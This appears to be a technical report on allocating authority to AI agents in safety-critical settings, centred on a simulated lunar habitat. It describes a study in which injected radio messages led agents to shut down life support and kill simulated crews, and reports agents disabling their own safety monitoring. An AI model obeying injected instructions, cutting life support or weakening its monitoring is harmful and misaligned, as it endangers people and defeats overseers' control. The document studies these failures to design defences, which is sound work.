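Fu and Gabriel's assistant helps engineers at two gas power plants trace the cause of an alarm or automatic shutdown. It can read data but cannot send anything to the control system. Before arriving at this design, the team had an image-reading model reconstruct the control logic from a 6,979-page printout, but only about half of the connections it extracted were right. Controls engineers then told them that the original design software could export the same information directly.

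In the second version, an agent planned its own searches of that information. The team replaced the agent with eight fixed search procedures and kept the language model for interpreting questions and explaining results. This raised the average correctness score from 85% to 94% and cut the median response time from 14.2 to 4.8 seconds. Another language model marked the answers, and all the questions came from templates about one alarm, so the scores are more useful for comparing the designs than for predicting accuracy in a plant.

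To test the assistant on a real event, the team replayed an October 2025 shutdown. The assistant traced it to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. A separate tool then found that the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. The plants' security rules keep usage data on site, so there is no evidence on whether engineers now find causes faster. Still, the comparison of the two designs suggests that an agent's freedom to plan is a disadvantage when engineers can list the possible operations in advance.

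NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes drives of 210 and 246 metres in December 2025 along waypoints chosen by Anthropic's model Claude. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers made only minor changes. They made one after looking at ground-level images of sand ripples that Claude had not seen, a good example of a human check that used separate evidence. The engineers expect the method to halve planning time.

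Human approval is also the usual arrangement in spacecraft research. In *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, Campanelli and Hiebl (2025) built agents that diagnose faults on a simulated satellite and propose commands, but an operator must click "Confirm" before any command that changes the satellite's state. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) also keeps its assistant for satellite power systems as a copilot, because people must retain control and responsibility.

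An experiment on the outside of the space station in September 2025 gave an AI agent a little direct authority. In *ASTREA*, Mousist (2025) used a small language model to supervise a controller that kept a computer from overheating by setting the speed of its processor cores. The agent could change only one number, which governed how much the controller experimented with new settings.

| Average result | Controller alone | With agent, 15-minute cycle | With agent, 90-minute cycle |
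|---|---|---|---|
| Times over the temperature limit | 66 | 82 | 22 |
| Processor use | 40% | 23% | 48% |

The agent needed up to eight minutes to answer, while the station passed from sunlight to shade every 45 minutes. On the short cycle, its advice was sometimes out of date when it arrived. On the longer cycle, which matched the station's orbit, it could use one orbit to prepare for the next. The results varied a lot between runs, so the increase from 66 to 82 may be due to chance, but the drop to 22 is more convincing.

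The delay came from running a model on a single processor core, and better hardware would shorten it. But a crew has only about 4 minutes to act if the habitat has a 10-square-centimetre hole, so an agent that takes 8 minutes to answer is too slow to help.

The language model with the widest authority controlled the heating and cooling in an office. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reports energy savings of 47.9% over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. According to *ThermoLLM* (2026), dissatisfaction with comfort also fell by 26.3%. These gains are large, but they depend on how well the previous system ran. The review classes the other 13 papers in its control category as research-stage, and finds more credible support for models that propose actions for a simulation or a person to check.

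Another safeguard besides outside approval is a supervising system that can override the agent. OPS-SAT, a European satellite that flew until 2024, let researchers run experimental software on a separate computer while the main spacecraft monitored it and could take back control at any moment. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) assumes the same arrangement for a robot's language model and notes that the European handbook on machine learning in space does not yet cover language models.

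None of these trials gave an agent control of equipment that people needed to stay alive. The trials fit Zhu and Cai's broader conclusion that the range of actions agents can take has grown faster than the evidence that they complete tasks reliably, recover from errors and stay within their authority.

### Habdank's simulated lunar habitat

One experiment put agents in charge of life support in simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) used a modified version of BioSim, a simulator that came out of research at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The habitat had four occupants and five compartments of 18 cubic metres each, the same total volume as the 90-cubic-metre example habitat.

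The agent's standing instructions were to keep the crew alive. Every four simulated hours it began a new watch, in which it could check the air, inspect equipment, read radio data and change power and flow settings. An episode lasted up to 24 watches, or four days. The crew followed a fixed schedule and could neither leave nor rescue themselves.

In most episodes, hostile text arrived with the radio data from the seventh watch on. The main version of the attack was meant to persuade the agent that keeping the crew alive was not its job. The attacker could not falsify a sensor or operate any equipment. Habdank counted a shutdown whenever an agent cut all power to either of the two carbon dioxide removal units or to the oxygen generator. The agent still received accurate readings and could restore power at any time.

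Habdank ran 893 episodes, and 720 of them, from ten model versions, passed technical checks. In the 38 full-length episodes without hostile messages, no agent switched off life support. One crew member died in one of these episodes, but the simulator includes random deaths. With hostile messages, the whole crew died in 35 episodes, and one to three crew members died after a shutdown in another 12.

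The results depended heavily on how the agent's instructions described the message channel. A "trusted" channel was the source of the agent's assignments, a "peer" channel carried messages that had no authority to command the agent, and an "untrusted" channel carried text of unverified origin. The table covers the main attack.

| Model | Trusted channel: began a shutdown | Trusted channel: still off at the end | Peer channel: began a shutdown | Untrusted channel: began a shutdown |
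|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 16 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 33 | Not tested | Not tested |

When Grok 4.7 received identical text on the trusted and peer channels, it complied every time on one channel and refused every time on the other.

Newer models mostly did better. The fairest comparison is between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 when both had the same instructions and received the same messages on the trusted channel. GPT-5.6 began a shutdown in 16 of 17 episodes. GPT-6 did so in 1 of 33, and restored the power one watch later. With 33 episodes, its true shutdown rate could still be as high as about 15%. Grok 4.7 improved only on the channels where the attack was already weaker. Claude Sonnet 5 never began a shutdown in 13 episodes, while the smaller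 Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5 of 10.

In 70 of the 90 main-attack episodes with a shutdown, the agent cut the power before any message named the equipment. A filter that searched incoming text for dangerous commands would have found nothing to block. Habdank recommends checking each action against the agent's standing duties when it acts, and deciding outside the model which channels may change those duties.

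GPT-5.6 agents often corrected themselves. They restored the power at least once in 39 of 48 episodes with a shutdown, and did so more often when carbon dioxide was high. Grok agents restored it in only 1 of 36 such episodes. Across all models, agents restored the power in 45 episodes but cut it again in 26 of them.

Habdank also tested whether agents protect life more firmly than they protect routine procedures. The agents received similar requests to skip a redundant data check, which had no physical effect. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one. On the trusted channel, GPT-5.6 finished one or more watches with life-support equipment switched off in 13 of 17 episodes, but skipped the check in only 5 of 17. This does not establish that the model valued the check more than the crew, because it could compare the claim about the check with its own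 instructions but often had no direct way to test the claims behind the lethal request.

The study has serious limitations, most of which Habdank points out:

- Groups were small, typically 6 to 20 episodes, and Habdank chose the statistical tests after seeing the data.
- Habdank selected the messages because they worked, mainly against Grok. The success rates are therefore not those of a typical attack.
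- The newer models faced messages that had defeated older ones, not messages written to defeat them. GPT-6 might do worse against a new attack.
- Agents may behave differently if they suspect a test. Grok 4.7's recorded reasoning described the setting as a simulation in 75% of episodes before the attack began, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6 under the same instructions. That did not make it safe, since it still shut down life support in every trusted-channel episode. GPT-5.6 left no reasoning record, so nobody can make the same comparison for GPT.
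- The simulator simplifies equipment and human physiology. Habdank states that the results support no conclusions about real habitat control.

Another reason the number of deaths is a poor guide to the risk in a well-designed habitat is that a real crew with an alarm and a fan switch outside the agent's control would have plenty of time to intervene. By the earlier calculation, carbon dioxide in a space this size takes more than a day to reach 4 kPa if removal stops. The experiment does establish that even a clear instruction to protect people is not a dependable barrier when the agent accepts new assignments from a channel that an attacker can reach.

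Agents can also exceed their authority when no one is attacking them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in October in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed, among other problems, that it had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

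### Does supervising agents erode the skills it requires?

If an agent can go wrong in these ways, the obvious safeguard is a person who checks its work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this job gradually makes people worse at it. They apply Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* to agents, in four steps:

1. Tests can't cover everything that a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works.
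2. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for approval so often that people stop looking closely.
3. People who leave their work to an AI lose practice, and with it the knowledge they need to notice mistakes.
4. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth explanations over careful ones.

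The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. For the second step, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers often assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The best evidence for the third step comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This study is much less relevant because it doesn't measure how well people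 supervise a machine.

The fourth step is mainly a prediction. Most of the evidence overall concerns people who used AI for their own tasks, over periods and in conditions quite unlike a space mission. This evidence makes the loss of skill plausible but doesn't show how quickly that would happen in a habitat crew.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, the first of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission for actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first reply is convincing, but the second matters less in a habitat, where the same version of an agent could run for a whole mission.

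Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who argue that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. But explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes the same attention that supervision depletes. Displays also can't make up for a shift that is too long or a supervisor who doesn't know the system.

The last objection is that people won't need to supervise agents once developers make them reliably follow human intentions. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of inattentive people could make agents worse. Given the results on the trusted channel, it would be unwise to plan a habitat around such advances.

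Their remedies include having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, planting known errors to test whether supervisors catch them, and requiring regular work without the agent. These suit a small crew, and the planted errors resemble the wrong diagnoses in the Berlin experiments. Two other remedies are much harder to apply with four people: sharing long supervision tasks so that each person can rest, and choosing supervisors who gain nothing from approving the agent's plan. Any crew member woken at three in the morning to review a plan gains from approving it, because they can then go back to sleep.

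### Which older findings still apply

| Older finding | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Compare response time with time to harm | Yes, and the agent's own response time counts too |
| Give the crew an override on a separate path | Yes, if the agent cannot reconfigure or disable that path |
| Use lockouts against dangerous commands | Yes, if they work outside the agent |
| Practise manual control and rehearse failures | Yes, with drills in which the agent is working but misled |
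| Let the machine adjust settings within limits that a person chooses | In part: something other than the agent has to enforce the limits |
| Show people what the automation is doing | In part: measured states still help, but the agent's explanation may not match its actions |
| Base trust on a track record | In part: good results in normal operation say little about hostile messages |
| Choose who acts first by expected cost | In part: the rule leaves out harm that begins without an alarm |

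The last row can change a decision. The expected-cost rule covers only what happens after an alarm. With the earlier figures for a leaking module, letting the machine act first reduces expected loss by about 85 units per alarm. A conventional hatch controller can't do much harm between alarms, but an agent with access to the whole habitat could switch off the scrubbers.

Suppose an alarm sounds once every 100 days, so the agent saves about 0.85 units a day. If an unprompted shutdown that nobody reverses causes a loss of 1,000 units, one about every 1,170 days would cancel the benefit. To be reasonably sure the true rate is lower than that, a programme would need about 3,500 days of operation without such a shutdown. Habdank's 38 episodes without hostile messages add up to 152 days. Restricting the agent to the hatch removes most of this problem and needs far less testing.

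Several assumptions behind conventional controllers no longer hold when the controller is an AI agent. Engineers could protect a conventional controller by guarding its panel, because it took orders only through its setpoints and switches. An agent may also follow instructions in text it reads, so they have to guard every source of that text. Engineers could also treat most failures as random, but an attacker who can write to a channel that two systems read can choose when to mislead both at once.

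Finally, a conventional controller behaves the same way after an update unless engineers change the relevant code, and they can usually identify what they changed. A new version of a language model may behave differently everywhere. Nobody could have known without rerunning the test that replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 would nearly eliminate shutdowns on the trusted channel, while replacing Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.7 would prevent none.

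## Allocating authority to an AI agent in a lunar habitat, and testing it

If a new model version can change everything an agent does, a habitat's safety should depend as little as possible on which version is running. The allocation below is meant to achieve this for the four-person, 90-cubic-metre habitat, which holds ordinary air at sea-level pressure in five 18-cubic-metre compartments. It gives the AI agent tasks where an agent may be useful and puts a simpler device between the agent and anything that could quickly hurt the crew.

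### A worked allocation

Once the designer has used the time to harm to work out who or what can act soon enough, the next question is what an agent could add. The table is a worked example for a habitat that nobody has built or tested, and some of its inputs, such as a 100-litre water reserve, are assumptions.

| Function | Time to harm | Who acts first | What the agent may change | Hard limits outside its reach | Override path | Fallback |
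|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | 16 hours to 2 kPa; 3 hours in one compartment with still air | A conventional controller; the crew do repairs | The target, between 0.2 and 0.4 kPa | Minimum speed for both scrubbers and all circulation fans | A switch beside each unit, wired to its motor | Both scrubbers run at a fixed high speed |
| Oxygen supply | About 3 days | A conventional controller | The production rate, within a narrow band | A restrictor in the pipe; a shut-off valve with its own sensor | A hand valve on the stored oxygen | A preset flow for four resting people |
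| Leak isolation | 40 minutes for a 1 cm² hole; 4 minutes for 10 cm² | The crew for slow leaks; a pressure-triggered device for fast ones | Nothing; it suggests where to search | No connection between the agent and the hatch motors | A lever and a hold button at each hatch | The crew put on masks and close hatches by hand |
| Fire suppression | A few minutes (assumed) | Smoke and flame detectors that cut power and airflow and release water mist | Nothing; it reports where smoke is spreading | Separate detectors, wiring and tank | Release and stop handles outside each compartment | Masks, hand-held extinguishers, closed hatches |
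| Water processing | About 8 days on the reserve | The agent, which then reports | Flow rates, cleaning cycles, choice of tank | A valve that blocks impure water; no access to the reserve | Hand valves on the plant | The plant stops and the crew drink the reserve |
| Maintenance scheduling | Weeks | The agent drafts and the crew approve | The order and dates of jobs | A lockout against taking both units of a pair out of service | The crew edit the plan | The last approved schedule, on paper |

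The oxygen row shows that a limit can lengthen the time to harm. If the supply stops, four people take about 72 hours to lower the oxygen to its level at 14,000 feet on Earth. Excess oxygen can build up much faster. The forgotten valve in the earlier example made the air oxygen-rich in four and a half hours. A restrictor that limits the flow to 0.2 kg an hour extends this to about 65 hours, whatever the agent, the controller or a crew member has commanded.

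In *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018) make the same point about uncrewed spacecraft in Mars orbit. They find that one of the two main reasons a spacecraft needs autonomy is the short time between the first sign of a fault and serious trouble, and that good design can lengthen that time.

Some of the limits conflict. For example, the fire system has to stop fans that the carbon dioxide limit keeps running. The wiring therefore needs a fixed order of priority, with fire and leak protection first, the minimum-speed limit second and the agent last. Once the fans stop, a timer should warn the crew that still air is safe for only a few hours.

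Fire suppression is otherwise fairly easy to allocate, because a needless release of water mist does little harm and the detectors can act at once. The hardest functions to allocate are carbon dioxide removal and leak isolation. Carbon dioxide removal allows plenty of time, but it is where a misled agent could do the most damage. To isolate a leak, the machine may have to close a hatch with someone behind it.

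### Carbon dioxide: limiting the worst command

In Habdank's simulated habitat, an agent could disable a carbon dioxide removal unit or the oxygen generator with a single command setting its power to zero. A minimum power setting on each unit, enforced outside the agent, would have blocked all of those shutdowns.

Protecting only those units would not have been enough. In one episode, an agent left them running but switched off the ventilation between compartments, and carbon dioxide rose to 6.6% of the air (about 3.6 kPa at the simulator's normal cabin pressure). Engineers therefore have to list every fan, valve and power supply whose loss could make the air unsafe, and set a limit for each.

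The limit should make the agent's worst permitted command tolerable. Suppose that at minimum speed the two scrubbers remove two-thirds of the crew's average output when carbon dioxide is at 0.4 kPa. At a fixed airflow, a scrubber removes gas roughly in proportion to its concentration, so the level settles where removal equals output:

0.4 × 3/2 = 0.6 kPa

That is above NASA's cabin limit and should set off an alarm, but it is far below 2 kPa, the level by which the designer wants any repair finished. Only a person standing at a scrubber can switch it off. The limiter can be a small circuit beside the motor that has no network connection and that a crew member can check with a meter.

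The case for giving the agent even this much authority is not strong. A conventional controller already holds the gas at its target. At most, the agent could save some power during the two-week lunar night or detect a clogging filter, and it needs no control authority to warn the crew about a filter. If a programme puts little value on the power saving, the crew should keep setting the target.

### Leak isolation: dividing authority by speed

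A pressure sensor can estimate how long the crew have before the cabin reaches 60 kPa:

time left = (P / rate of fall) × ln(P / 60)

The small hole listed in the table initially lowers the pressure by 1.35 kPa a minute and the large one by 13.5 kPa a minute, which gives the table's times of 40 and 4 minutes. If the device acts whenever less than 10 minutes remain, the crew have almost half an hour to search for the small hole, while the device responds to the large one immediately.

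The agent also has to identify which hatch to close. Once the fans stop, air from the other four compartments flows towards the leak. With the large hole, this makes a draught of about 20 centimetres a second through a 0.8-square-metre hatchway, which a simple sensor can detect. The small hole makes a draught of only 2 centimetres a second, which is hard to distinguish from the air currents around warm equipment, but it leaks slowly enough that people have time to look for the leak themselves.

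If the leaking compartment is empty, the device sounds a warning and closes the hatch 20 seconds later, by which time the pressure has dropped by about 4.4 kPa. If a sensor detects someone inside, it makes sense to hold the hatch open for two minutes so that they can get out or others can fetch them. Closing it would leave them about 45 seconds before their compartment reached 60 kPa, whereas after two minutes with the hatch open the whole habitat is still at about 78 kPa, slightly more than in an airliner at cruising height.

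Deciding what should happen after two minutes is harder, because it may mean weighing one life against three. The crew and the programme should settle this before the mission rather than leave it to an agent during the leak, when the agent may be wrong about who is where and more air escapes during even a few seconds of reasoning. For a slow leak, the agent could be quite useful as an adviser, for example by listing the seals that people have recently worked on.

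### Testing the allocation

In the first test, engineers replace the agent with a program that sends the most harmful commands the agent's tools allow, such as setting power to zero, setting contradictory targets or switching a fan on and off every second. If the air stays safe, the result holds for any model that uses the same tools. A limiter that checks each command separately also has far fewer cases to test than the agent.

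| Test | How to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Worst commands | Replace the agent with a program that misuses its tools | Every limit holds and carbon dioxide stays below 1 kPa |
| Injected faults | Stop fans, jam valves and freeze sensors, singly and in pairs | The fallback starts within a tenth of the time to harm |
| Misled agent | Put false instructions in every channel it reads, written afresh for the version in use | No unsafe change to the equipment, and a log of every attempt |
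| Tired crew | Wake someone at 4 a.m. after a 20-hour day, with the agent offering a wrong diagnosis | They restore airflow by hand within 30 minutes |
| Lost communication | Cut the link to Earth, then the agent's link to the controllers, halfway through a job | Valves end in safe positions and conventional control continues |
| Uncrewed running | Run the habitat empty, with a machine giving off the crew's heat, moisture and carbon dioxide | 3,000 hours without a command that a limit has to block |

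The takeover drills give a realistic value of h, the chance that a person acts correctly and in time. In the earlier example of a leaking module, the crew should make the decision when h is above about 0.89. A programme would need 26 consecutive successful drills to be 95% confident that h reaches that figure. Repeating the drills with the same four people is less informative than testing 26 different people, since one crew may be unusually good at the task.

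The communication test matters most if the model runs in a data centre on Earth. A radio signal takes less than three seconds to reach the Moon and return, so running the model on Earth may work well until the link fails. Bayt requires that the functions keeping the crew alive work without Earth, so a remote agent should control only functions whose fallback can last through an outage. Cutting the link between two steps of a job is a better test than cutting it while the agent is idle, because the first step may have opened a valve that the second was supposed to close.

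NASA prefers an uncrewed flight test before a crewed one, although Bayt accepts that this may not be feasible for every phase. An empty habitat is a good test of power, cooling and communications. According to Badger and colleagues, most systems run in the same mode when the crew are away, but life support is an exception because it has no crew to support. A machine that releases about 4 kg of carbon dioxide a day can partly stand in for the crew, but it can't reproduce actions such as waking up, putting on a mask or closing a hatch. Badger and colleagues note that the response to leaks and other emergencies still relies heavily on the crew and the ground.

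### NASA's test of a dormant habitat

NASA has tested autonomous software on a simulated empty habitat in a multi-day demonstration at Johnson Space Center. *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, by Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, describes a scheduler, diagnostic programs and a power controller that together ran 13 real and simulated pieces of equipment. This was conventional planning software without a language model.

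The team ran eight scenarios. They disconnected flight computers, corrupted data and introduced a fault in the life-support equipment. In the hardest scenario, the habitat entered a 55-minute eclipse, and five minutes later a failed switch cut off one of its two batteries:

1. The system shed the three lowest-priority loads, which together drew 1.1 kilowatts.
2. The remaining equipment would still have used about 1.20 kilowatt-hours in a full eclipse, but the other battery could safely supply only 1.13.
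3. The next load on the list was an experiment rack with a freezer, which could stay off for no more than 30 minutes.
4. The scheduler switched the rack off for exactly that long, which saved 0.1 kilowatt-hours and brought the total just under the limit.

All the software performed its functions in every scenario. This is good evidence that separate programs can detect a fault and agree on a new plan without people. It is weaker evidence of how often they would fail. Even if the eight scenarios had been a random sample of faults, eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Aaseng and colleagues state that their fault coverage was incomplete, and some of the software ran on desktop computers instead of flight hardware.

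The first three loads that the system shed as "non-essential" were the oxygen generator's fan, the cabin air fan and the monitor that analyses the air. These priorities were reasonable for an empty habitat in a simulation. If such software were reused with people aboard, the same priorities would stop the air circulating and remove one way of noticing that it had stopped. The agent should therefore have no access to the priority list, and the first person to enter should turn a physical switch that moves air equipment to the top of it.

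### What failure-free running can prove

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. By this rule, Habdank's 38 episodes without hostile messages or shutdowns are consistent with a true rate of up to about 8% per episode. The rule also applies to running time, so the 152 days those episodes cover can't rule out an average of one shutdown every 51 days.

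Showing that a system fails less than once per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a failure, or 342 years in a single habitat. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Two papers from 1993 extended this arithmetic into a general argument about life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered failure rates as low as one per billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems. Confirming a rate that low by testing would take hundreds of thousands of years. Running several independently written versions doesn't avoid the problem, because someone would still have to show that they rarely fail together, which is just as hard to measure.

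Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. They found that other kinds of evidence, such as a careful development process and experience with similar products, could not justify the extreme figures either.

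Airliners have built up an excellent record with software that nobody could have proved to this standard beforehand, but large fleets fly many hours with the same software, and a lunar programme may have only one or two habitats. Simulation suits such a programme better, because it could run three million hours as 31,250 four-day episodes in parallel. This removes much of the problem of time but makes the result depend on how closely the simulator resembles the habitat, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a simulation. Clean episodes also provide little evidence about conditions they didn't include, such as hostile messages on a trusted channel.

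The arithmetic becomes much more manageable if a simple device stands between the agent and the equipment:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the limiter fails

To keep harmful events below one per million hours, a programme could show that the agent gives fewer than one dangerous command per 1,000 hours and that the limiter fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. Showing the first takes 3,000 hours, or 125 days, without a dangerous command. Showing the second takes 3,000 tests without a failure, or 50 hours at one test a minute. Habdank's clean episodes total more than 3,000 hours, but they come from different models, so they don't establish the rate of dangerous commands for any one model.

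Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent. If the limiter also fails in 5% of the cases where the agent fails, perhaps because the agent can change the limiter's settings, it reduces the risk about 20-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The agent would then need to run for about 17 years without a failure. A limiter can also fail silently, so the crew should test it regularly by sending it a command it should block.

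NASA's rules are based on similar reasoning. Bayt accepts that it is "very difficult" to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour, and therefore requires the habitat to be able to limit the effects of any that occurs.

### Widening authority in stages

The evidence for an agent builds up slowly, so its authority should too. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents in May with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that it recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding from there. One way to do this in the habitat is:

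| Stage | The agent's authority | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Reads a copy of the data and records what it would do | 3,000 hours without an intended command that a limit would block |
| Advice | Suggests actions, which the crew carry out | In a simulator, the crew follow at least 95% of its correct advice and at most 10% of its wrong advice |
| Consent | Prepares commands for the water plant and drafts maintenance plans | 90 days in which people understood every correction they had to make |
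| Limited action by day | Runs the water plant, then adjusts the carbon dioxide target, and reports each change | Every crew member passes a night-time takeover drill |
| Limited action at all hours | The same functions at night | None; the agent goes no further |

The agent never gets authority over leak isolation, fire suppression or the limits themselves. Its authority is widened at night last, even though the crew can do least then, because the conventional controllers and protective devices already cover the night. The agent's extra help is therefore worth less than having someone awake to notice its mistakes.

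A six-month stay lasts about 4,400 hours, so one crew might see the agent move up only a stage or two. Most of the evidence will have to come from the uncrewed period and from an identical habitat on Earth. Hours on Earth should count only if the agent there is the same version and has the same instructions, tools and message channels as the one on the Moon.

Withdrawing authority should be easier than granting it. Any crew member should be able to do it alone and at once, while restoring it should take two people and, if the link is working, the ground. These events should trigger it automatically:

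- A limiter blocks a command. The agent drops to advice for that function until someone can explain what happened.
- The agent reports a reading that nobody took or an action that nobody carried out. It drops to advice for every function.
- The agent tries to change a limit, a log or its own monitoring. It loses all its tools.
- Unexplained instructions appear in a channel that it reads. The crew disconnect the channel and return the agent to shadow mode until they have checked its recent actions.
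- A crew member fails a takeover drill. The agent loses its authority at night even though it did nothing wrong, because the back-up for it no longer works.
- Engineers update the model. The new version starts again in shadow mode.

The last rule is burdensome because it resets the count of clean hours to zero, but it is still the right default, since GPT-6 and Grok 4.7 changed so differently from their predecessors under the same attack. The old version can keep working while the new one runs in shadow mode, and the habitat should keep a copy of the old version in case the new one does worse. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools should also count as updates. If someone discovers mid-mission that an attack works on the old version, disconnecting the channel the attack uses is probably safer than installing an untested replacement.

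An unchanged model can also become less accurate when its surroundings change. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns of this drift. A new type of filter or two extra visitors should therefore lead to a shorter round of tests.

### What the rules require

NASA certifies a design for a defined class of missions. Before each crewed mission, managers check whether the system or its use has moved outside the certified boundaries. If it has, NASA requires a "delta" certification, which covers only the affected items. Bayt lets several people demand one, including the programme manager and the technical authorities.

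When the model version changes, the affected items may include everything the agent can act on. If the case for the crew's safety depends on a restrictor, a minimum fan speed and a separate alarm, and none of these has changed, the delta certification can focus on whether the agent still does useful work and reports it honestly. Without such limits, the delta certification could be nearly as large as the original.

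The European Union's AI Act has a broader requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. It probably wouldn't apply to a NASA habitat, but it will affect suppliers who sell AI for critical infrastructure in Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that, under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

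Those duties will take effect later than planned. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Commission lists critical infrastructure among the areas with the earlier date.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents. An automatic emergency stop works only if someone anticipated what should trigger it, and a safe state may not exist after an irreversible action. They also argue that the Act requires suppliers to design oversight measures into a system but barely requires the organisations using it to put those measures into practice.

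The habitat allocation addresses part of this criticism. Stopping the agent is safe because conventional controllers keep the air clean without it, and the hard limits work even if nobody foresaw the failure. But a stop button can't recover water that the agent has already vented, so the agent has no access to the reserve tank. The criticism about users applies fully to a habitat, because even a well-designed override is little help to a crew that has stopped practising with it.

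Nine agencies in seven countries jointly issued CISA's 2025 principles as guidance for the owners of plants and utilities. The principles cover AI agents and warn of prompt injection, false alarms that distract operators and the loss of manual skills. NSA's summary (2025) highlights keeping a person in the loop for critical decisions, fail-safe mechanisms and sending plant data out to a separate AI system. The shadow stage is a version of that last arrangement.

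According to the 2025 principles, language models typically work in a plant's business systems, sometimes on exported data, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. This is a description of common practice, not a prohibition, but it shows that an agent that adjusts a carbon dioxide target would go well beyond what most plants do. The May 2026 guidance has a sensible test for such a step. In a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, it tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The agent in this allocation may therefore change the carbon dioxide target, because lowering it is easy to reverse, but must never operate a hatch, because closing one may not be.
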